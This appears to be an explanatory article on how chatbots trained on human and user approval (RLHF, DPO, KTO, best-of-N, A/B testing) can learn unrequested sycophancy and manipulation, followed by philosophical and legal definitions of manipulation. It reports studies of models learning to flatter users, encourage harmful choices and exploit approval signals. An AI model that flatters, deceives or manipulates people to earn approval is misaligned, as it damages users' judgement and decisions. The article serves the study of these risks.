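# Detecting manipulation that AI models learn without being trained or asked to persuade

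## How chatbots are trained on what people like

Emergent manipulation is manipulation that an AI model learns in training although no developer, prompt or training example called for it. Manipulation here means influencing people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, though researchers define it more precisely in different ways. The concern applies mainly to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI. Companies build these on large language models, which are programs that produce text one piece at a time, and adjust the models using records of which replies people liked. People may like a reply because it helped them, or because it flattered them or told them what they hoped to hear, and a thumbs-up looks the same in either case.

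### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it predicts the next word or word fragment as well as possible. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to faith-based organizations, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

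The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model on them with the same next-word objective, so that it responds like an assistant. Lambert puts the useful scale at around a million prompts. This teaches the model to imitate good answers, but the procedure doesn't rank one acceptable answer above another.

Suppose a user writes that work has been miserable for months and asks whether to quit. An instruction-tuned model might produce a cautious reply, with questions about savings and other job offers and a suggestion to wait a few weeks. On another run, it might produce an encouraging reply, with praise for the user's courage and advice to trust their gut. Both are fluent and on topic. The next stage of training determines which kind of reply the model usually gives.

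### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based fine-tuning is further training on judgements of which replies people like better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT. It relies on the observation that people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

An annotator, usually a paid contractor with written guidelines, sees both replies to the question about the job and picks one. The form may offer grades such as "much better" and "slightly better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser. The winner only has to seem better than the other reply, so both could be bad advice.

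Developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the score. The usual recipe assumes that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the encouraging reply scores one point above the cautious one, the formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. With a three-point gap, the prediction rises to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score replies that no person has judged.

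In the last step the chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left alone, this process can end in nonsense that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity they maximize is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

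where the distance is a statistical measure called KL divergence, and β sets how much drift costs. A small β means strong optimization pressure: the training pushes hard toward whatever scores well. If annotators tended to prefer encouragement, the model now tells more people to trust their gut, including people whose situations no annotator ever saw.

A simpler method, best-of-N selection, has much the same effect without changing the model. The chatbot drafts N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Suppose the model writes the encouraging reply a quarter of the time and the reward model always ranks it first. With four drafts, the user gets encouragement 68% of the time, and with sixteen, 99%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats the two methods as versions of one operation that takes the replies the starting model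 could already give and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lowering the drift penalty or raising N strengthens this shift. Developers can also make it permanent by fine-tuning the model on the top-scoring drafts.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. For each reply it computes an implied score, β × log(new probability ÷ old probability), which is high when training has made that reply more likely. DPO puts these scores into the formula above and adjusts the chatbot itself until the preferred reply outscores the rejected one. Human choices enter the training just as they do in RLHF, along with any bias in them.

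Lambert describes a broad move toward using comparisons made by AI models as well as by people, and notes that the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Questions such as whether to quit a job have no checkable answer, so training on them still depends on approval from a person or an AI model.

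### Learning from thumbs and hearts

Annotators are expensive, but users rate replies for free. However, a user normally sees only one reply and clicks thumbs up, thumbs down or, most often, neither, so there is no pair to compare. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for learning from these single ratings. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who showed that people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO uses the same implied score as DPO, and its reference point is the model's average drift from its starting version. Training pushes the scores of replies marked good above that point and the scores of replies marked bad below it, with a separate weight for each kind. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, although it used only single good-or-bad labels.

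With KTO, feedback from the user who asked about the job can train the chatbot directly. They read the encouraging reply, feel relieved and click thumbs up. The developer gathers many such clicks, runs KTO, releases the new model and gathers clicks on its replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used this kind of loop in experiments with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Each round uses the newest model's replies, so a habit that earns approval in one round appears more often in the data for the next.

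Users also judge from a different position than annotators do. The person who clicked thumbs up has a stake in the answer, and clicked within minutes, long before anyone could know whether quitting was wise. Annotators can have a similar problem when they rate replies to their own prompts. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, whether the same person should do both, since separating the roles might reduce sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice). In thumbs data, the user who writes the prompt also rates the reply.

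*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained models on user reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, but only about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart, using a million examples in which the share with hearts was raised to a tenth. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each of which drafted four replies at a time and learned from the best. All three versions used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

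The heart-trained models became more cheerful, but they also said goodbye more often, which nobody had planned. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two heart-trained versions, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Saying goodbye too early is not manipulation, but here a reward for approval produced an unrequested behaviour in a real product because of an accidental correlation in the data. Training on session length would presumably have taught the model to keep people talking instead.

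### Choosing which model to ship

Companies commonly run an A/B test before releasing a new model, assigning users at random to the old or the new version and comparing what they do. OpenAI describes small tests that look at thumbs up and down, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. In Meta's test, where each version answered at least a million prompts, Han and colleagues found that the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. The larger gain raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. The smaller gain barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the calculation may overstate its significance because it treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

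Usage patterns include engagement measures such as session length, messages sent and return visits. Companies differ on which of these they want to increase. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but adds that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Like a thumbs-up, a return visit is ambiguous. The user with the miserable job may come back because the advice was good or because the chatbot, unlike anyone else they talk to, always takes their side.

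Approval and engagement are also linked. Han and colleagues compared new users' feedback on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, and the same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy a product may simply give more hearts. They were still part of the team's reason for training on hearts rather than retention, which is slow to observe and hard to predict from a single reply.

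Using an A/B test to decide which model to release is a form of optimization as well as measurement. Suppose a company has ten candidate models, none trained on user feedback, that differ by accident in how often they encourage people to quit their jobs. The company tries each one on a sample of users and releases the one with the most thumbs-up. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of replies. If the candidates' approval rates follow a bell curve and the test measures them without error, the winner's rate will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The company then builds its next candidates from that winner, so the effects of selection accumulate. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it never trained on engagement, even though it used engagement to choose which model to release.

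Such selection can happen even before any user sees the candidates. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier model versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average predicted heart score with the change in hearts recorded in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, and they recommend using the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to decide whether to release a model. A/B results can also outweigh human doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of its A/B results, although some testers had found the model slightly off.

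### Four origins of influence

Suppose a chatbot pushes the unhappy employee toward resigning. The user may have asked it to, by writing "talk me into it", or an operator (a business that builds its product on the model) may have told it to encourage resignations because the business finds jobs for people. A developer may also have deliberately trained the model to persuade, for instance by rewarding it whenever a listener changed their mind.

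A third possibility is that the model learned the push from pretraining. The web is full of sales copy, self-help slogans and flattery, and a model that predicts such text can also produce it. Finally, the push may be a by-product of feedback training. If the developer rewarded responses that people approved of, and people approved more of encouraging ones, the model would have learned to encourage more. The manipulation is emergent in the sense used here only if it arose in this last way.

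Tactics inherited from the starting model need to be distinguished carefully from by-products of feedback training, because that training works on replies the model can already produce. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, optimization makes some of the starting model's possible replies more common and others rarer. The model could already produce the encouraging reply to the employee before anyone clicked on it. Feedback training can explain only how much more often the tactic appears afterwards, or in which conversations it now appears. A single transcript from a finished chatbot is not enough to tell whether a tactic was inherited or is a by-product of feedback training.

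Williams and colleagues note that some users may rate replies strategically to steer a model toward harmful behaviour. In that case the users intend the result even though the developer does not, so it is closer to sabotage than to an accident of training.

### What a full finding has to show

To conclude that feedback training has made a chatbot manipulative in a way that matters, a researcher has to show that the model uses manipulative tactics unasked, that those tactics change what people believe or do, and that training on feedback caused the model to use them. Researchers often call the first of these propensity and the second efficacy.

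A chatbot can have a propensity to manipulate people without being effective at it. For example, it may flatter an employee and hide the risks of quitting, but the employee may ignore it. A chatbot can also change people's decisions without manipulating them. If people who talk to it resign more often than people who do not, it may have given them sound reasons or information they lacked. Neither result shows whether feedback training caused the chatbot's behavior. To test that, a researcher needs two versions of a model that differ only in the feedback training, such as checkpoints (saved copies) from before and after it.

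Existing work tends to cover only some of these parts. Williams and colleagues compared a model before and after training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and found that it had learned to encourage harmful choices. This bears on both the model's propensity to manipulate and the cause. Language models played the users, so the experiment could not measure an effect on people. Meta's test had real users, random assignment and versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to heart reactions. It is good evidence that the training changed both the model and the users' reactions, but hearts do not measure changes in beliefs or decisions, and the habits the team reported were cheerfulness and saying goodbye early.

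Findings about different models also cannot be combined as if they described one model. One chatbot may flatter users unasked, a second may change minds when a researcher instructs it to persuade, and a third may learn deception from simulated users, without any of them doing all three.

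## What counts as manipulation when nobody intended it

Measuring how often a chatbot manipulates people requires a definition of manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with human manipulators in mind, but have not agreed on one. Many of these definitions refer to the manipulator's intent. That works well enough for a con artist, but is harder to apply to a chatbot that has learned from thumbs-up clicks to encourage users to quit their jobs. Its developers did not intend this, and it is unclear whether the chatbot can intend it.

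### Four accounts

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, "bypassing" fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message makes viewers want a drink without any thought. It doesn't fit guilt trips, nagging or peer pressure, because the target thinks about them, often at length. A looser version counts every influence that isn't rational, which is too broad because it includes a graphic warning that tells smokers nothing new and smart clothes at a job interview. Widening "reason" to include some emotional appeals would require saying which ones, which is what the definition was supposed to settle.

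A second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996) defines it as trying to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The best counterexamples involve pressure without trickery. A teenager who nags for a phone until the parents give in has told no lies and stirred up no misplaced emotion. In his later Mistake Account (2025), Noggle replies that nagging succeeds when the parents act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. It is still disputed whether all pressure works this way.

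Trickery theorists also disagree about whose standards make a mental state faulty. Some say the manipulator must regard it as faulty, while others say it must actually be faulty. The second, objective version is easier to apply to a chatbot because it doesn't require finding out what the model "thinks". However, a sincere adviser who passes on a false belief also produces a faulty mental state, so this version needs a further condition to exclude honest mistakes.

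*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Technical researchers still treat manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users about manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

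Some manipulation seems to happen in plain view, though. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, retells a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He says all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. The guilt trip can work even if it is obvious to her. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that she gave in to a bad reason that she could recognize as bad.

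Klenk also objects to the requirement that manipulation stay hidden on grounds that don't depend on intuitions about such cases. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer notices. If manipulation must stay hidden, whether the salesman manipulated the buyer depends on the buyer's alertness, and customers who fail to notice are partly responsible for being manipulated. Susser and colleagues do allow for failed attempts, but on their view the salesman has manipulated the buyer only if the buyer stays unaware.

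On Klenk's alternative account, someone manipulates if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows the person any reasons for it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, develops this into the indifference view, on which whether someone manipulates depends on what explains their choice of method. If a salesman would use either flattery or fuel-economy figures, depending on which sold more cars, then a wish to show the buyer good reasons doesn't explain his choice.

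This view has some odd results. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulating those voters, and so are many parents of small children. Klenk accepts the result about parents because he uses "manipulation" neutrally, without implying that the act is wrong. He also concedes that too many generative AI systems may count as manipulative on this view. A chatbot trained only for approval aims at approval in everything it writes, so even its correct explanation of photosynthesis would count as manipulation.

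### Four axes for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features that a definition of manipulation might require (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how each could be measured, without choosing a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's state of mind. In the earlier example, the encouraging reply relieves the employee, and that relief leads to the thumbs-up. Such a path doesn't prove manipulation, because the model may never learn to exploit it. Manipulation can also happen without an incentive, since there is a tiny chance that an untrained model would output a highly manipulative message.

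Carroll and colleagues include intent in their definition of manipulation to separate accidents from regular patterns. For them, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. In their example, a system trying out actions while it learns might once do something covert and harmful that its training happens to reward. Without a condition about intent, a definition would call this manipulation even if the system never came to do it regularly.

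Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. It is less clear what a chatbot's users have to be unaware of. They may know that they are talking to a program without knowing how its developers trained it or why it picked one reply over another. Asking users whether the chatbot steered them is also unreliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

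Judging harm requires a baseline, usually what would have happened to the person without the system. The person's earlier views can't serve as the baseline, because people change their minds all the time, often for the better. Estimating how their views would have changed without the system requires value judgements, such as whether a drift to the political left or right counts as natural. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. But that definition would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster, which must influence pupils to be useful.

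### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Some of these definitions seem to rule out emergent manipulation altogether. The argument goes like this:

1. Manipulating someone requires intending to influence them.
2. A chatbot has no intentions, so it cannot manipulate anyone. Only the people behind it can.
3. In the emergent case, none of those people intended the influence.
4. Therefore nobody manipulated the user.

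Two definitions of manipulation support the first premise. Susser and colleagues include "intentionally" in theirs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason.

The conclusion is still hard to accept. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short essay by philosophers, imagines an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm that suggests videos to interest people and measures their interest by how long they watch. The algorithm comes to show users propaganda for insurrection alongside advertisements for guns, and even viewers who find the videos repulsive keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, yet it is tempting to say that something manipulated those viewers.

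One reply is that AI systems do have intentions in the relevant sense. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner under which, roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better option given its goals and its model of the world. Under another definition, which Ashton adapted from criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Neither definition mentions consciousness, but both are hard to apply to language models because nobody can directly observe what a language model expects or values.

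Kenton and colleagues offer a more behavioural criterion for agency, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Carroll and colleagues suggest adapting this criterion to intent. Suppose flattery stops working on the employee and the chatbot switches to guilt, then to urgency, always pushing toward resignation. The chatbot then appears to be pursuing a result, whatever is going on inside the model. A reasoning model's written working may add similar evidence.

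Other replies weaken the first premise. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her as a way of making them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Young children also seem to manipulate people before they can form complicated plans. These cases weaken the requirement of intention but don't remove it, since everyone in them still wants something.

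Klenk goes further by replacing intention with function. A website's difficult cancellation process has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designer intended. On this view, a chatbot can manipulate if its replies serve to win approval and are not selected for showing people good reasons.

Another definition, based on effect alone, counts any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making as manipulation. This is too broad, as an example in the Cardiff University essay shows. Daniel, three months sober, is at dinner when he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. The essay therefore adds the condition that the behaviour must exist partly because it has this kind of effect. The stranger's appearance doesn't meet this condition,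 since it doesn't depend on how Daniel reacts. The Instagram algorithm does meet it, since it shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching.

That condition suits emergent manipulation well, since feedback training makes some replies more common because of how people reacted to them. But the condition also depends on a behaviour's history, so two chatbots could send identical messages and only one of them would be manipulating the user. Flattery that a model learns from sales copy is also hard to classify, since the copywriters used it because it worked on customers.

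A philosopher who rejects all these replies can still call the chatbot's influence "manipulation-like", or blame developers who took too little care over what their product might learn. The employee who quit on bad advice is no better off under either description. The intent requirement is useful because it excludes accidents, but requiring a recurring pattern of behaviour can also exclude them, without any claim about the model's mind.

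### Neighbouring kinds of influence

A chatbot persuades the employee rationally if it offers reasons they can evaluate, such as how many months their savings would last. It coerces them if it leaves them only one acceptable option, perhaps by locking their files until they resign. As Susser and colleagues point out, both kinds of influence are usually open, and the employee would know what was happening.

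Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. A chatbot does this when it lists resignation first among a user's options, and it has to list some option first. Susser and colleagues sort nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct one. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, perhaps with good justification. Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but it would still be wrong for one of them to use the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

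Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Susser, Carroll, Akbulut and their colleagues all treat it as a special case of manipulation, though *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* argues that neither category contains the other. Manipulation can also rely on true statements. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who wants to keep a person off a plane and so brings up real, recent crashes. A test that only looked for false statements in a chatbot's replies would miss this kind of manipulation.

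Sycophancy is a matter of how a reply relates to the user's views, whereas a reply is manipulative because of how it influences the user. A chatbot that calls a film a masterpiece because the user loves it is sycophantic, but it has hardly damaged anyone's judgement about a decision. If it tells the employee that only brave people walk away from a steady salary, the flattery damages their judgement by making caution feel like cowardice.

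Honest error can mislead people as badly as manipulation. A chatbot with outdated information may overestimate how quickly an employee who wants to leave will find another job, but it would make the same mistake with an employee who hoped to stay. If it gave optimistic estimates to people who wanted to leave and pessimistic ones to people who wanted to stay, outdated information would not explain the difference.

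### Harm to reasoning and harm from results

Akbulut and colleagues, building on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues, distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the method itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to think a decision through. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or behaviour and the change is against their interests. An employee who ignores a manipulative push to resign has suffered process harm but not outcome harm.

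The DeepMind team measures process harm by propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative cues, and outcome harm by efficacy, or how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Both measures are proxies that differ from the team's definition. The definition includes the word "deliberately", but researchers can count cues in a transcript without establishing intent. Good arguments also change beliefs, so the team calls the second measure persuasive efficacy.

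European law gives more weight to results. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must come from appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

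Under the words "or the effect", a company cannot escape the ban merely by showing that it never wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. But the ban covers manipulative techniques only if they are "purposefully" manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before legislators settled the final text, interprets that word through incentive, intent and covertness, and uses the functional sense of intent that Carroll and colleagues propose. On this reading, a chatbot trained on feedback could use purposefully manipulative techniques even if no engineer intended it to. A court might instead look for a purpose among the people who built or deployed the chatbot.

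The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of serious, large-scale harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The two texts could still treat the same chatbot differently. A chatbot that talks one user into losing their savings may cause significant harm in the sense of Article 5 without posing a systemic risk. Systemic risk might instead come from a habit that makes millions of people slightly worse at judging advice, even if none of them is seriously harmed. Akbulut and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason to measure small harms as well.

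Waiting for harm is also impractical before a release, when a company can examine its model's replies but has no record of how they affected people. Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to test whether a chatbot is capable of it. Evaluations therefore have to rely on process harm and on small, safe changes in belief or behaviour, even if a legal case would need more.

### Four replies

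Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a café on a street that already has five, and a chatbot calls the plan visionary. On the trickery account, the praise looks like manipulation because it gives the user a false belief and misplaced confidence. On the hidden-influence account, the answer depends on what has to be hidden, since the user can see the praise but not the training that made it likely. On the indifference view, the praise is manipulation if the chatbot praises plans because praise pleases people. But the chatbot may just be bad at judging cafés. One way to check is to see whether it also praises the plan when the user presents it as a competitor's idea.

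In the second case, a user says goodnight and the chatbot replies that it will miss them, as some companion apps do. If the user stays another half hour out of guilt, the reply has worked much like the father's remarks about New York. The emotional appeal is open, so Susser and colleagues would probably not call it successful manipulation unless the user was unaware of how it worked. A trickery theorist would object that the guilt is misplaced, or that the reply encourages a false belief about the chatbot's feelings. Some users will smile and log off, and a user who has asked for a fictional character may enjoy the line as part of the story. A single reply is weak evidence of manipulation, but it would be stronger evidence if the chatbot sounded sadder whenever a user tried to leave.

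The third chatbot recommends a medication the user is keen to try and doesn't mention that it often causes weight gain, which the user would hate to hear. Everything it says is true. This is probably the clearest case for the hidden-influence view, since people rarely notice an omission. It also fits Noggle's point about attention, because the reply draws the user's attention away from something relevant. However, every reply leaves something out, and a short one may drop a side effect to stay brief. The omission becomes suspicious if the chatbot regularly leaves out the drawbacks people dislike and mentions less important ones that don't bother them.

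In the last case, a user mentions chest pain and the chatbot warmly replies that it is worried and that they should see a doctor today. This does not seem manipulative, because concern fits the situation, the user can see the reason for it, and the warmth draws attention to that reason. The looser version of the bypassing account might still call it manipulation because warmth is not an argument. The judgment that the reply is not manipulative is harder to defend on the indifference view if training favoured warmth only because people like it. One could answer that annotators also reward good medical reasons, so approval and reasons together explain the reply, but it would be difficult to show how much each contributed.

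The good outcome is not what makes the reply acceptable. If the chatbot had invented a statistic about sudden death to frighten the user into going, it would have manipulated them, even if the visit saved their life.

### A working definition

These cases suggest a definition that researchers can apply without first determining what a chatbot intends. A chatbot manipulates people when it systematically influences what they believe, feel or do by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. It can weaken their reasoning, for example, by giving them false or slanted information, stirring up emotions that don't fit the situation, or wearing down their resolve. "Systematically" means that the behaviour recurs in similar conversations and depends more on what will move or please the person than on the facts of their case.

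An attempt can fail with a particular user and still belong to such a pattern, so the definition covers a model's tendency to manipulate as well as successful influence. It also covers tactics inherited from pretraining, although those tactics alone do not count as emergent manipulation.

Susser and colleagues would object that this definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden, a requirement that would exclude many of the pleas chatbots make when users say goodbye. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a mind would say the definition describes something that only resembles manipulation. Much of what it covers would also be legal under Article 5 of the EU AI Act because it doesn't cause significant harm.

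It also leaves room for disagreement about individual replies, because people differ over which emotions fit a situation and which omitted facts mattered. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that manipulation can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. Cohen adds that much manipulation is harmless or even useful, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go more smoothly. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to name the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. In a study of chatbots, this would mean reporting how often each tactic appears, such as giving unearned praise or making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, so that readers who define manipulation differently can still use the results.

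## Why training on approval can reward influence over the user

A chatbot can get more approval without becoming more helpful, either by giving people more of what they already like, such as agreement or reassurance, or by changing people so that they like its later replies more. In the example of the employee who wants to quit, the chatbot does the first when it praises the plan because the employee is hoping for praise. It would do the second if, over weeks of conversation, it persuaded the employee that their cautious friends are cowards, and the employee then gave its later encouragement a thumbs-up as a result.

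The first mechanism requires no planning, and a short piece of mathematics describes it. Researchers have studied the second mostly in simulated recommender systems, programs that choose which posts, articles or videos a person sees next.

### Exploiting what people already like

Shapira and colleagues start from the RLHF objective in the first section but write the weight of the drift penalty as 1/β, so here a larger β means stronger optimization pressure, not weaker. If training reaches the best possible solution, the probability of each reply to a given prompt becomes

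new probability = old probability × exp(β × score) ÷ Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β × score) over the starting model's replies. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. The solution takes this form because the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence from exactly this distribution, and that divergence falls to zero only when the model matches it.

Now take any behaviour, and let g equal 1 for replies that show it and 0 for the rest. Its frequency after training is the old average of g × exp(β × score), divided by Z. Subtracting its old frequency leaves

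change in frequency = covariance of g and exp(β × score) ÷ Z,

with the covariance measured over the starting model's replies. The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average weight, exp(β × score), than the replies that don't. It makes no difference whether the developer wanted the behaviour or knew about it.

As a hypothetical example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. The starting model agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in the other 70%. The reward model gives every agreeing reply a score of 1.0 and every correction 0.5. At β = 2 the weights are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for agreement and exp(1) ≈ 2.72 for correction, so the tuned model agrees in

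(0.3 × 7.39) ÷ (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72) ≈ 54%

of its replies. At β = 5 the figure is 84%. By the formula that links scores to choices, a gap of half a point means that people would pick the agreeing reply only 62% of the time. A fairly mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model.

The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model's replies are split between agreeing with the user and not. If it had agreed in only 1% of its replies, the same scores would have raised agreement to about 3% at β = 2 and 11% at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the starting model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. The effect is probably larger for requests for advice than for questions of fact, because a model could plausibly answer a request for advice either way.

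Strong training pressure can increase a behavior that weak pressure reduces. Suppose every candid reply scores 1, while 95% of flattering replies score 0 and the most charming 5% score 3, so flattery scores much worse on average. If the model starts out flattering users 30% of the time, training with a pressure of β = 1 lowers this to 24%. But at β = 2, the few charming replies get so much weight that flattery rises to 55%. A developer who checked only a lightly tuned checkpoint would have concluded that training reduced flattery. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible.

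Best-of-N selection works in much the same way. A draft that outscores a fraction U of the starting model's replies is chosen over the other N − 1 drafts with probability U^(N − 1). The change in a behaviour's frequency is N times its covariance with this probability, so a larger N favours behaviours that are common among the very highest-scoring drafts.

### How raters' bias gets into the scores

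Optimization amplifies an existing bias in the scores. To trace that bias to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater would choose the agreeing reply, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice. Averaging these log-odds over all mixed pairs gives the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices fit the usual formula and the data are unlimited, the statistic is positive exactly when the reward model gives agreeing replies a higher average score. In that case, light optimization increases agreement.

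The statistic can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth, perhaps a grovelling one, wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the statistic is about −0.09.

The statistic can also be positive for users with opposite views on the same topic, since raters may reward agreement with whoever is asking. A positive value therefore doesn't imply a slant toward one side of a debate, and a data set that covers both sides of every question can still train a model to agree with the user.

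Evidence that raters have this preference is older than the theory. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added either a user's tentative wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 64 replies that sided with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The replies that sided with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the larger reward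 models were no less biased.

On most prompts, these reward models scored the truthful reply higher. Style may also explain part of the 30% to 40%. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, and the supportive ones may have scored well because they sounded warmer or more certain. The comparison did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

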